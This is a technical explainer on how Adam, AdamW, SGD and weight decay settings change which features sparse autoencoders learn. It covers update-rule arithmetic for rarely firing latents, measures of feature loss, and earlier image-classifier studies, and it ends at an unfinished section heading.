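# How optimiser and regularisation choices affect which features sparse autoencoders learn

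## Sparse autoencoders, optimisers and weight decay

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a larger one, the subject model. It rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few parts from a long list. Researchers hope that each part stands for something a person can recognise, such as a language, a tone of voice or a kind of punctuation. A feature is a property of the input that the subject model represents in this way. SAEs belong to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's behaviour from its inner workings.

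Two SAEs trained on the same subject model can learn different features. The data, the training objective and the SAE's design all affect which features it learns. The choice of optimiser, the learning rate and weight decay, which steadily shrinks a network's weights towards zero, may seem like routine settings, but they possibly affect the features too.

### Superposition

Individual neurons mostly do not correspond to single features. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a layer of n neurons can hold more than n features because each feature has its own direction in activation space, nearly perpendicular to the others. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022)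 demonstrated the effect by training a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was usually absent, the network kept more of them. Features stored this way interfere with each other, in that one active feature looks like faint activity in its neighbours, but this happens less when features are rarely active. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. If it does, neurons are the wrong unit of analysis, and many of the features worth finding are rare.

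### The equations of a sparse autoencoder

To pull such features apart, an SAE usually has many more hidden units than the activation vector has entries. Bricken and colleagues studied a layer of 512 neurons with SAEs of between 512 and 131,072 hidden units. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, went up to 16 million on the language model GPT-4. Each hidden unit is a latent. Latent i has an encoder vector eᵢ, which detects, and a decoder vector dᵢ, which writes. For an activation vector x the SAE computes

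zᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

x̂ = b + Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ

Here zᵢ is the activation of latent i, and ReLU is the function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The number cᵢ is a learned offset for that latent. The vector b is a shared offset, which the SAE subtracts at the input and adds back at the output, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. Training looks for the vectors and offsets that make the following loss small on average:

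‖x − x̂‖² + α Σᵢ zᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, known as L1 because it sums the absolute values of the activations (which are never negative here), and α sets its strength. Without the penalty, the SAE could use hundreds of latents on every input. Researchers would like to penalise L0, the number of latents active on an average input, but it is a count and has no useful gradient, so they penalise L1 instead.

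The stand-in has a loophole. Divide a latent's encoder vector and offset by ten and multiply its decoder vector by ten: the reconstruction is exactly what it was, the same latents are active, and the latent's share of the penalty has fallen by nine tenths. An SAE could drive the penalty towards zero in this way without becoming any sparser. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore follow the common practice of holding every decoder vector at length one, a unit-norm decoder. The alternative is to leave the length free and price it in, with the penalty

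α Σᵢ zᵢ‖dᵢ‖

which the same rescaling leaves unchanged. Anthropic trained one type of SAE with an unconstrained decoder norm, but not its TopK SAEs, which have no L1 term to exploit.

L1 also causes shrinkage. Suppose a single latent has a unit-norm decoder vector that points along a feature, and the feature is present with strength a. With activation z and penalty coefficient α, the loss is (a − z)² + αz, which is minimised at z = a − α/2. The activation is therefore α/2 below the feature's true strength, and if the feature is weaker than α/2, the best activation is zero. This means the objective alone can prevent a latent from representing a weak feature, whichever optimiser is used, as long as it finds the minimum. The Gated SAE of Rajamanoharan and colleagues reduces shrinkage by calculating whether a latent is active separately from how strongly it is active, and applying the penalty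 only to the first calculation.

TopK designs drop the penalty. In Gao and colleagues' version, the encoder computes eᵢ · (x − b) for every latent, keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. The loss is only the reconstruction error. The person training the SAE picks k directly instead of searching for the α that gives the desired sparsity.

Sparsity penalties and weight decay penalise different quantities. A sparsity penalty applies to activations, so a latent that is inactive on a batch adds nothing to the penalty. Weight decay applies to the encoder and decoder weights, regardless of the input.

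### SGD, Adam and AdamW

A network trains in steps. At each step the computer takes a batch of data and calculates the gradient g, which gives, for every weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes of the weights. The simplest is stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. With θ for the weights and η for the learning rate, its rule is

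θ ← θ − ηg

There are two ways to add a pull towards zero. One is an L2 penalty: add (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the loss, where λ sets the strength of the pull. The gradient of this term is λθ, so the step becomes

θ ← θ − η(g + λθ) = (1 − ηλ)θ − ηg

The other method, decoupled weight decay, shrinks every weight by a fixed fraction at each step, outside the gradient calculation. The right-hand side above already has that form, and for plain SGD the two methods are identical once the coefficients match. That is why people often use the two names interchangeably, including in software.

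They come apart with Adam, the optimiser that Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

m̂ = m / (1 − β₁ᵗ), v̂ = v / (1 − β₂ᵗ)

θ ← θ − η m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

All of these operations apply to each weight separately. m is a running average of recent gradients, and v is a running average of their squares. The constants β₁ and β₂, usually 0.9 and 0.999, set how slowly older gradients lose influence on these averages. Both averages start at zero and are too small at first, so the divisions in the third line correct them, with t the number of steps so far. The constant ε, usually 10⁻⁸, prevents division by zero. The most important operation is the division by √v̂, which is roughly the typical size of that weight's gradient. If every gradient were a hundred times larger, the step would stay the same, apart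 from the effect of ε, because m̂ and √v̂ would both grow a hundredfold. Kingma and Ba counted this among Adam's advantages, along with the fact that η roughly bounds the size of each step.

Adam with an L2 penalty puts the pull into the gradient before anything else happens:

g ← g + λθ

and then runs the lines above. The pull passes through both averages, and Adam divides it by √v̂ along with everything else. AdamW, from Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, leaves g alone and changes only the last line:

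θ ← θ − ηλθ − η m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

Suppose two weights both equal 0.5, with η = 0.001 and λ = 0.01, and their gradients have typical sizes of 1 and 0.1 respectively. AdamW pulls both weights towards zero by 0.000005 per step. Under Adam with an L2 penalty, the pull on the first weight is about the same, but the pull on the second is ten times as strong because Adam divides it by 0.1. An L2 penalty inside Adam therefore shrinks weights with small gradients faster than weights with large ones, whereas decoupled decay shrinks all weights at the same rate. Loshchilov and Hutter prove that no choice of L2 coefficient can make the two methods equivalent when an optimiser rescales the gradients of different weights by different amounts. They also show that, in a simplified case where the rescaling stays fixed throughout training, decoupled decay is equivalent to an L2 penalty that multiplies each squared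 weight by a factor proportional to the typical size of its gradient.

"Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization" aimed to improve prediction accuracy, not interpretability. It reports that on image classification AdamW cut test error by about 15 per cent relative to Adam with an L2 penalty, and that the best decay setting depended much less on the learning rate. Neither result is direct evidence about which features a network learns.

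When λ = 0, the weight decay term in AdamW and the L2 term in Adam's gradient both vanish, so both optimisers reduce to Kingma and Ba's original Adam algorithm. A difference between an Adam run and an AdamW run therefore cannot come from decoupled weight decay unless λ is above zero.

In practice, weight decay is often above zero because of a default in PyTorch, a widely used library for training neural networks. PyTorch's documentation for *Adam* gives a default weight decay of 0 and describes the setting as an L2 penalty. In PyTorch's *Source code for torch.optim.adamw*, the default is 0.01, and the AdamW class does little more than call the Adam code with decoupled weight decay switched on. The default learning rate, β₁, β₂ and ε are the same for both. So changing only "Adam" to "AdamW" in a training script switches weight decay on. An experiment that makes only this change compares some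 weight decay with none, so it can't show whether decoupled decay differs from an L2 penalty of similar strength.

The same decay coefficient can also produce different amounts of decay in different implementations. PyTorch multiplies the coefficient by the learning rate, as in the formula for AdamW above, so at the default settings each weight loses one part in 100,000 per step. Loshchilov and Hutter do not multiply by the base learning rate, so in their formula the same coefficient of 0.01 would remove one per cent per step. The terminology has also caused confusion. In the PyTorch forum thread *Weight_decay in torch.Adam*, a user quotes an earlier version of the documentation, which said that Adam's L2 penalty followed the proposals of Loshchilov and Hutter, and points out that the code contained an ordinary L2 penalty. A paper that reports only "Adam with weight decay 0.01" therefore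 leaves some doubt about what its authors ran.

### Two networks, two optimisers

An optimiser is used twice, first to train the subject model and then to train an SAE on the frozen model's activations. Bricken and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in 100 billion tokens of text. They then trained an SAE to reconstruct 8 billion of the transformer's activation vectors, using the Adam optimiser and an L1 penalty for sparsity. The two training runs used different data and objectives, and each had its own optimiser settings.

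"The effect of weight decay on features" can refer to decay in training the subject model or in training the SAE. Decay in the subject model may change which features exist and how they lie relative to each other, and no SAE setting can recover a feature that the subject model never formed. Decay in the SAE can only change which of the subject model's features the SAE finds. Weight decay is routine in training large language models, but standard SAE recipes omit it. D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues argue in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* that in language models it works mainly by changing the effective learning rate and keeping low-precision arithmetic stable, and hardly at all by reducing overfitting. A finding about decay in one of the two trainings is not evidence about the other without further argument.

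### Three ways to lose a feature

If the subject model represents a feature but a trained SAE has no latent for it, one possible reason is that a latent died after learning the feature or before it could. A latent is dead if it has not activated over a long stretch of data, which Gao and colleagues set at 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, up to 90 per cent of the latents in their SAEs died. They reduced this to 7 per cent in their largest SAE by initialising the encoder as the transpose of the decoder (tied initialisation) and adding an auxiliary loss, which gives dead latents a gradient by training them to reconstruct the remaining error. Besides the optimiser, causes of dead latents include the sparsity penalty and the input data. A dead latent does not always mean a lost feature, since another latent may already represent that feature.

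A feature can also disappear by merging with another, so that one latent responds to both. Suppose two features point in perpendicular directions and are both present at strength 1. Two unit-norm latents, one per feature, incur an L1 penalty of 2α. A single unit-norm latent that points halfway between them reconstructs the same input with an activation of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41α. The merged latent reconstructs inputs that contain only one of the features poorly, so merging can reduce the loss when the two usually occur together. The fraction of dead latents would not reveal this loss of a feature, because no latent has died.

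Features can also merge in the subject model, for a different reason. Bricken and colleagues consider a model with one on-off neuron and four equally common features, of which exactly one is present at a time, each followed by a different next token. If the neuron responds to only one feature, the model predicts that feature's token perfectly and otherwise splits its probability equally among the other three tokens. The average cross-entropy loss (the usual measure of error in next-token prediction) is then ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron responds to two features, the model always splits its probability equally between two tokens, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.69. They add that the argument depends on cross-entropy and need not hold for squared error, which SAEs minimise. It therefore gives more reason to expect merged features in subject models than in SAEs.

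An SAE may learn a feature under some random seeds and not others. The seed sets the starting weights and often the order of the data, so changing it alone can produce a partly different set of latents. If a latent appears in one Adam run but not in one AdamW run, weight decay may have removed it, or the AdamW run may have missed it by chance. Distinguishing between these explanations requires several seeds per setting.

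### Measures

No single number registers all of these losses. The studies of the subject rely on six measures.

| Measure | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery of known features | Features on a prepared list that some latent matches | Every feature that is not on the list |
| Dead fraction | Latents that stay silent over a stated window of data | Merged features |
| Cross-seed consistency | Latents that reappear, by cosine similarity, after retraining from another seed | Mistakes that recur under every seed |
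| Loss recovered | How well the subject model still predicts when reconstructions replace its activations | Rare features, which barely move an average |
| Automated interpretability score | How well a written description of a latent predicts when it activates | Features that have no latent at all |
| Steering success | Whether adding a decoder vector to the activations changes the output as intended | Whether the encoder detects the feature |

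Recovery is the most direct of these measures, and it is nearly ideal for synthetic data because the experimenter created the features and knows all of them. For a real model, researchers have to choose which features to look for. Gao and colleagues collected 61 binary classification tasks and measured how well the best single latent predicted the answer to each. They concede that this method relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural. The dead fraction doesn't require a list of features, but it depends on the length of the test window. A latent for something that occurs once in 50 million tokens will usually count as dead in a 10-million-token test, even if it works perfectly. Cross-seed consistency is based on cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, so the share of latents that "reappear" depends on the experimenter's cut-off.

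Loss recovered is less objective than it looks. It is defined as (L₀ − Lₛ)/(L₀ − L), where L is the subject model's ordinary loss, Lₛ is its loss when the SAE's reconstructions replace the real activations, and L₀ is its loss when zeros replace them. Using zeros raises a language model's loss so much that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. The 16-million-latent SAE of Gao and colleagues scored 98.2 per cent, yet GPT-4 with that SAE in place predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute. Reconstruction error is also unreliable. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE using one latent per input could reconstruct everything perfectly, without discovering anything, by scattering its latents over the whole space.

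To compute the automated interpretability score, a language model writes a description of a latent and then tries to predict the latent's activations from it. A description can be far too broad and still score well. Gao and colleagues cite a unit that responded to the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but the description "stop" still earned a high score. An SAE that lost fine distinctions could therefore look about as interpretable as one that kept them. Human judges are more careful but slow. Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared two SAE designs using ratings of 342 latents, with "no" scored as 0 and "yes" as 2. They found a mean difference of 0.13, which was too small to rule out no difference. A study of that size could easily miss a modest effect of an optimiser setting on interpretability.

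Steering tests whether a latent's direction has any effect on the subject model. In Google DeepMind's *[Full Post] Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, a single latent for anger improved on an existing steering vector for anger in the language model GPT-2 XL, but the results for weddings were mixed.

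## What the update rules predict for a latent that rarely fires

A latent that does not fire on any input in a batch gets no gradient from the SAE's loss. ReLU is flat below zero, so a small change to the encoder vector or the offset does not change the latent's activation. The gradient for the decoder vector is proportional to that activation, which is zero, and the sparsity penalty is zero too. A TopK latent outside the k largest also gets no gradient unless an auxiliary loss provides one. If the training script includes weight decay or an L2 penalty, the latent's weights then change only through that shrinkage and whatever the optimiser carries over from earlier steps. Rare latents spend most of training in this state, compared with a step or two for common ones.

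### The pull on a silent weight

Take a single weight w of a silent latent. With an L2 penalty its whole gradient is λw, and plain SGD gives

w ← (1 − ηλ)w

Once AdamW's running averages have fallen to near zero, it shrinks the weight at the same rate as SGD with an L2 penalty, because its weight decay never enters those averages. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) points out that this match holds only for SGD without momentum. With a momentum of 0.9, SGD with an L2 penalty shrinks the weight about ten times as fast.

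Adam with an L2 penalty behaves differently. The average m̂ settles near λw and √v̂ near λ|w|, so λ cancels when Adam divides one by the other:

w ← w − η · λw / (λ|w| + ε) ≈ w − η · sign(w)

Here sign(w) is 1 or −1. The weight moves towards zero by about one learning rate per step, whether the penalty is strong or weak.

Suppose the learning rate is 0.0002, the decay coefficient is 0.01 and a weight starts at 0.05, roughly the size of each entry in a unit-length vector with 400 entries. The following figures are calculated from the update rules, not measured, and assume a constant learning rate, a latent that never fires and running averages that contain only the penalty's gradient. Under AdamW the weight shrinks by two parts in a million per step, and about 67 per cent of it is left after 200,000 steps. Under Adam with an L2 penalty it loses 0.0002 per step, which is 2,000 times as much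 as AdamW removes on the first step, and reaches zero in about 250 steps.

These settings are close to current practice. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on synthetic data, trains SAEs using Adam with a learning rate of 0.0003 on 200 million samples in batches of 1,024, or about 195,000 steps. The learning rate falls linearly to zero over the final third. If those runs had used AdamW with a weight decay of 0.01, the weights of a latent that never fired would have kept about 61 per cent of their size.

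The figure of 250 steps is somewhat too low, because v̂ still includes larger gradients from when the weight was larger. If the full rule is applied step by step from the start of training, about a quarter of the weight remains after 250 steps and one per cent after about 600. This correction barely narrows the difference from AdamW.

Yaguchi, Suzuki and colleagues (2018), in *Adam Induces Implicit Weight Sparsity in Rectifier Neural Networks*, analysed the same situation for ReLU units in image classifiers. They proved that under Adam with an L2 penalty, the decay is doubly exponential while the weight keeps its sign. The steps needed to fall below a small target δ grow like log log(1/δ), compared with log(1/δ) for SGD. Lowering the target from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸ therefore doubles the steps for SGD but adds only a fixed number for Adam. The proof shows that the limit is zero if the weight converges,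 but doesn't guarantee convergence. In a trial run, one weight fell from 0.2 to around 10⁻¹⁰ and then oscillated there. Mehta, Kim and Theobalt (2018), in *On Implicit Filter Level Sparsity in Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared the update rules at low gradients and also found that Adam with L2 shrank weights fastest, even with smaller coefficients.

AdamW's advantage in the example depends on multiplying the weight decay coefficient by the learning rate, as PyTorch's *AdamW* does. Loshchilov and Hutter don't multiply by the learning rate, so in their version a coefficient of 0.01 would halve a silent weight in 69 steps, faster than Adam with L2. Mehta and colleagues don't either, so their coefficient of 0.0001 corresponds to 0.1 in PyTorch at their learning rate of 0.001.

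### Direction and threshold

A latent can stop detecting its feature long before its weights reach zero. While a latent isn't firing, AdamW shrinks every entry of its encoder vector by the same fraction, so the vector gets shorter but keeps its direction. Adam with L2 moves every entry toward zero by roughly the same amount, so the small entries reach zero first. For example, entries of 0.05 and 0.01 become roughly 0.04 and 0 after 50 steps, which rotates the vector by 11 degrees. If the latent later fires again, it may respond to a slightly different property of the input.

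A negative offset also matters, because it sets a threshold that the encoder's response has to exceed. Suppose a feature contributes 1.25 to eᵢ · (x − b) and the offset is −1, which gives an activation of 0.25. Once the encoder vector has lost a fifth of its length, the contribution no longer exceeds the threshold, and the latent doesn't fire even when its feature is present. By the arithmetic above, the vector shrinks this much in about 50 steps under Adam with L2 and about 112,000 under AdamW. After that, the latent receives no gradient from the loss, so it can recover only if something else changes, such as the shared offset b.

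This example assumes that the decay applies to the encoder but not to the offset. Jedryszek and Crook (2026) likewise penalise only the encoder and decoder weights in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*. If AdamW decays the offset too, eᵢ and cᵢ shrink by the same fraction. For a fixed b, the sign of eᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ then stays the same, so the latent fires on the same inputs but more weakly. In a TopK SAE, however, the threshold is the k-th largest response, so a latent with a shrinking encoder vector drops in the ranking and fires less often.

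### From firing rates to gaps

How much this matters depends on how many steps pass between activations. With batches of 4,096 shuffled inputs, a latent that fires on one input in a million fires about once every 244 steps. The table applies the example's settings to one average gap. Its last column uses the simple estimate of one learning rate per step.

| Inputs that activate the latent | Average gap in steps | Weight lost under AdamW | Weight lost under Adam with L2 |
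|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.4 | 0.0005% | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 24 | 0.005% | 10% |
| 1 in 1 million | 244 | 0.05% | 98% |
| 1 in 10 million | 2,441 | 0.5% | all |
| 1 in 100 million | 24,414 | 5% | all |

A gap of 2,441 steps covers ten million inputs, after which Gao and colleagues count a silent latent as dead. By then AdamW would have shrunk the latent's weights by half a per cent, so a latent that was merely rare could fire again almost unchanged. Adam with L2 might have shrunk the weights to nothing. Gaps also vary in length, and if activations are independent, about one in twenty is more than three times the average. Smaller batches lengthen every gap in steps. At the batch size of 1,024 in *SynthSAEBench*, the latent that fires once per million inputs would go 977 steps between activations on average.

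Mehta and colleagues separate two effects. Under both L2 and decoupled decay, a weight that the loss rarely updates goes through more shrinking steps per useful update than one it updates often. Adam also rescales the L2 gradient, which further disadvantages weights with rare or small gradients. Switching from Adam with L2 to AdamW removes only this second effect. The first effect accounts for the steady rise in the table's AdamW column.

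### What Adam retains from the last activation

If a latent fired recently, v also includes a contribution from that activation, which the estimate for Adam with L2 left out. Let G be the weight's gradient in the batch where the latent last fired. That step added (1 − β₂)G² to v, so with β₂ = 0.999, √v was at least 0.032G immediately afterwards. √v then takes about 1,400 steps to halve. Until G's contribution fades, Adam divides the penalty's small gradient by a much larger number, so the weight shrinks slowly.

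With G = 1, the weight of 0.05 takes about 3,700 steps to halve. With G = 0.1 it takes about 900, compared with about 140 for a latent that has never fired. An activation can therefore protect a latent for thousands of steps, longer than the gap between activations of a one-in-a-million feature.

Averaging the loss over the batch can remove this protection. If one input out of 4,096 activates the latent and contributes a gradient of 1, the average is only about 0.00024. The penalty's gradient in the example is 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, so the activation is too small to protect the weight. With a penalty coefficient of 10⁻⁶ instead of 0.01, the same activation would protect the weight well, and the weight would take about 5,300 steps to halve. Although λ cancels out when the latent doesn't fire for a long time, it still affects how soon after an activation the fast decline begins.

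Kingma and Ba chose a slow average because they considered β₂ close to 1 necessary for robustness to sparse gradients, and they suggest that gradients become sparser late in training as hidden units specialise. Mehta and colleagues used β₂ = 0.99 in their image classifiers, so √v halves in about 140 steps. Units in those networks lose their protection about ten times sooner than latents in an SAE with β₂ = 0.999.

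When gaps are short compared with this memory, v hardly changes between activations. Adam then divides the activation's gradient and the penalty's gradient by nearly the same number, so the net change in the weight depends on their totals. With an L2 coefficient of 0.01, the penalty's gradient on a weight of 0.05 adds up to 0.12 over a gap of 244 steps. If the loss is averaged over the batch, the single active input would need to contribute a gradient of about 500 to offset this. The coefficient is therefore very large for a rare latent, even before accounting for Adam's rescaling, which increases the penalty's relative effect.

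In AdamW, the size of G cancels out instead. An activation that pushes the weight outwards moves it by about 15 learning rates, or 0.003, regardless of the gradient's size as long as it is well above ε. Decay removes only 0.000024 before the next activation.

### When the penalty is too small to rescale

The constant ε keeps λ from cancelling when the gradient is very small. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) shows that a constant gradient g far below ε gives a step of about η|g|/ε instead of the usual η. The paper considers this case rare in reinforcement learning, where gradients are typically dense, but it is much more likely for a silent latent with a tiny L2 penalty.

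In the example, the penalty's gradient equals ε when λ × 0.05 = 10⁻⁸, or λ = 2 × 10⁻⁷, and the weight then moves at half speed. At much smaller coefficients, the weight shrinks by a fixed fraction ηλ/ε per step. This has the same form as AdamW's decay but is 100 million times as strong for the same λ. Even an L2 coefficient as small as 10⁻¹⁰ inside Adam therefore shrinks a silent weight about as fast as a decay of 0.01 in AdamW.

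Jedryszek and Crook tried nonzero penalties from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁴, on both sides of this threshold. Their penalty has no factor of ½, so its gradient is 2λw and a weight of 0.05 moves at half speed when λ = 10⁻⁷, one of the values they tried. If the penalty gradients passed through Adam with ε = 10⁻⁸ and a learning rate of 0.0002, a long-silent latent's weight would keep 99 per cent of its size over 200,000 steps at λ = 10⁻¹² and 45 per cent at 10⁻¹⁰. At 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ it would initially move at almost full speed, so the tenfold difference between them would hardly matter during a long silence.

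The threshold also depends on where the software adds ε. PyTorch adds it to √v̂, after taking the root. Yaguchi and colleagues put ε under the root, where a value of 10⁻⁸ sets a floor of 10⁻⁴. With their rule, the penalty on the example weight would become too small to rescale at a coefficient of about 0.002, ten thousand times the threshold in PyTorch.

### Momentum on silent steps

Adam's other running average, m, decays faster. With β₁ = 0.9, it loses a tenth of its value at each step without a gradient, and it continues to move the weight until it has faded. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) makes this point about sparse gradients in general and shows that in some variants of Adam, whose averaging constants change over time, the updates can grow without bound while the gradient stays at zero. This can't happen with the usual fixed constants,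 because m fades much faster than √v.

Adam still updates a latent on steps when it doesn't fire. PyTorch skips a parameter tensor that has no gradient at all, but SAE code commonly stores all the encoder vectors in one tensor. If other latents fire, that tensor has a gradient, and the entries for the inactive latent are zeros. PyTorch's *SparseAdam* updates only the averages and weights whose gradients are nonzero, but it requires gradients in a special sparse format that ordinary SAE code doesn't produce.

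For an isolated activation, the weight moves almost the same total distance whether or not it keeps moving on silent steps. Suppose v contains only the trace of that activation. With β₁ = 0.9, the weight moves by 3.2 learning rates on the step where the latent fires and by about 29 more over the silent steps that follow. With β₁ = 0, it moves by 32 learning rates at once and then stops. In both cases, the step where the latent fires exceeds η, which usually roughly bounds each step, because √v is small compared with a fresh gradient after a long silence. If the next activation is 244 steps away, the movement is over long before then with either setting.

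Momentum matters more for a latent that has been firing regularly and is losing strength. Suppose the loss pushes its weights in a steady direction until the latent falls silent. With β₁ = 0 the weights stop moving at that point, but with β₁ = 0.9 they move further in the same direction by about nine times the learning rate, or 0.0018 in the example, while the loss can no longer correct them. If all 400 entries of the encoder vector move against the same unit-length input, the latent's response to that input falls by a further 0.036. This could keep a latent silent if it was just below its threshold, but would hardly matter for one far below it. Lowering β₁ should therefore help modestly, mostly for latents near their thresholds, though only trials can show whether the benefit is visible in practice.

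Setting β₁ to zero would not prevent the rapid decline under an L2 penalty. When a latent goes many steps without firing, the penalty's gradient is nearly constant between steps, so its running average almost equals its current value. The division by √v̂ is the same whether or not β₁ is zero. In the classifiers of Yaguchi and colleagues, RMSprop, which is essentially Adam with β₁ = 0, drove weights to zero much as Adam did.

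### The encoder and decoder together

So far the argument has treated each weight separately, but a latent's encoder and decoder depend on each other. The rescaling behind the L1 loophole, which multiplies the encoder vector and offset by a positive number s and divides the decoder vector by s, leaves the reconstruction alone but changes the L2 penalty on the two vectors:

(λ/2)(s²‖e‖² + ‖d‖²/s²)

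This is smallest when the two vectors have equal length, and its value is then λ‖e‖‖d‖. Since training is free to find the best s, an L2 penalty on both vectors amounts to a penalty on the product of their lengths. (It also limits the loophole, because making the decoder vector very long now has a cost.)

The product determines the latent's gain, the share of a feature's strength that appears in the reconstruction. A penalty proportional to the gain has the same form as L1, so it can push the gain all the way to zero, which removes the encoder and decoder vectors together. *Theoretical Analysis of Sparse Optimization* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) builds on a general version of this result, in which L2 penalties on K numbers multiplied together correspond to a penalty on their product raised to the power 2/K. With two factors the power is 1, which gives L1.

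To see which latents it would remove, suppose a feature has strength a on a fraction f of inputs, and one latent with zero offset is perfectly aligned with it and responds to nothing else. If the latent's gain is p, its part of the average loss is

f a²(1 − p)² + λp

The minimum is at p = 1 − λ/(2fa²), or at zero if fa² is below λ/2. With a = 1 and λ = 0.01, minimising the objective removes every feature that occurs on fewer than one input in 200. To keep a one-in-a-million feature, λ has to be below 0.000002. The sparsity penalty removes a lone feature if its strength is below α/2, regardless of its frequency, because that penalty applies only when the latent is active.

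This cut-off comes from the objective, so it would apply to any optimiser that reached the minimum, including plain SGD. Adam's rescaling affects how quickly a latent reaches it. AdamW doesn't minimise this objective. Loshchilov and Hutter's result for fixed rescaling shows that its decay acts like an L2 penalty that is weaker for weights with small typical gradients, as the weights of rare latents tend to have. But decoupled decay on both vectors reduces the gain through each of them. In the first example, where each silent weight kept 67 per cent of its size after 200,000 steps, the product of the two lengths would keep only 45 per cent.

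A latent that has shrunk close to zero is also slow to grow back. The encoder's gradient is proportional to the decoder's length, and the decoder's gradient is proportional to the latent's activation, so both gradients shrink with the latent. Xu and colleagues analyse the same difficulty in simpler products of weights and show that rescaling each weight's step can help training move away from zero. Adam could therefore rebuild a tiny latent faster than SGD, but only if the latent still fires, because otherwise there is no gradient to rescale.

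### A unit-norm decoder

Holding every decoder vector at length one removes the freedom to choose s. The decoder's share of the penalty is then a constant, and Jedryszek and Crook note that the penalty acts on the encoder alone. In the simple model above, the loss becomes

f a²(1 − p)² + (λ/2)p²

with its minimum at p = 2fa²/(2fa² + λ). This is never exactly zero. At λ = 0.000002, where the unconstrained objective would just remove a one-in-a-million feature of strength 1, the constrained one keeps half its gain. A strong penalty is still destructive, since λ = 0.01 would leave a gain of 0.0002.

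In a real SAE, a weakened latent can still stop firing completely, because a negative offset or TopK's ranking can keep a latent with a small gain from activating. Its encoder vector then shrinks towards zero with nothing to counteract the shrinkage. This may be one reason Jedryszek and Crook saw most latents collapse in their TopK SAEs under an L2 penalty, even with unit-norm decoders.

The constraint does not fully cancel the decoder's penalty when the penalty's gradient passes through Adam. That gradient, λd, points along the decoder vector, so under SGD it changes only the vector's length, which the constraint restores. Decoupled decay also changes only the length. But Adam rescales each entry separately, and on a silent latent it turns λd into a step of nearly equal size for every entry. This rotates the vector, and restoring its length does not undo the rotation. For example, a decoder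 vector with entries 0.8 and 0.6 would slowly turn towards the first axis. Removing the part of the gradient parallel to the decoder vector before calling Adam prevents this if the penalty is in the loss, but not if it comes from Adam's own weight-decay setting, because Adam adds that term afterwards.

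## Adam, AdamW and lost units in image classifiers

In 2018, two groups compared the optimisers in image classifiers, not SAEs. Mehta and colleagues wanted to explain why some units in their networks stopped responding to any image, and Yaguchi and colleagues wanted smaller networks for devices with little memory. Both found that Adam with an L2 penalty eliminates many units and that SGD reaches similar accuracy without eliminating any, but they disagree about AdamW.

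### The two comparisons

Mehta and colleagues trained a seven-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have 10 and 100 classes and 50,000 small training images each. The network had 1,856 filters, units that respond to the same pattern at every position in an image. Batch normalisation rescales each filter's output to mean zero and variance one, multiplies it by a learned scale γ and adds a learned offset β, and the result then passes through a ReLU. Mehta and colleagues counted a filter as inactive if the absolute value of its γ ended up below 0.001. The table gives averages over three runs.

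| Training method | Inactive, CIFAR-10 | Test error | Inactive, CIFAR-100 | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, L2 penalty of 0.0001 | 70% | 10.5% | 47% | 36.6% |
| Adam, decoupled decay of 0.0001 | 40% | 11.2% | 3% | 36.2% |
| SGD, L2 penalty of 0.0001 | 0% | 11.8% | 0% | 37.4% |
| Adam, no decay or penalty | 0% | 11.0% | 0% | 40.3% |

SGD also eliminated filters when the penalty was strong enough, but accuracy then fell sharply. With a coefficient of 0.001, 27 per cent of the CIFAR-10 filters became inactive and the test error rose to 21.8 per cent. With Adam, 24 per cent became inactive at a coefficient of one millionth, and the test error was 10.9 per cent.

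Yaguchi and colleagues first trained a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Under Adam with an L2 coefficient of 0.0005, the weight vectors of 70 per cent of the units shrank to practically zero, which they defined as a length below 10⁻¹⁵. None did under SGD with momentum, or under Adam without L2. Accuracy was between 98.3 and 98.5 per cent in all three cases. In a deeper network trained on CIFAR-10, removing the zero vectors eliminated 53 per cent of the parameters after Adam with L2, but none after AdamW or SGD with momentum.

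Most of the lost units were probably redundant. When Yaguchi and colleagues varied the width of the MNIST network, 291 of 500 units survived, 300 of 1,000 and 288 of 2,000, while a network with only 100 units kept them all. In the CIFAR-10 network of Mehta and colleagues, deleting the inactive 70 per cent of filters left the test error at 10.5 per cent. But neither study had a list of features to check, and losing a feature that mattered for only a few images would barely change overall accuracy.

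### The selectivity hypothesis

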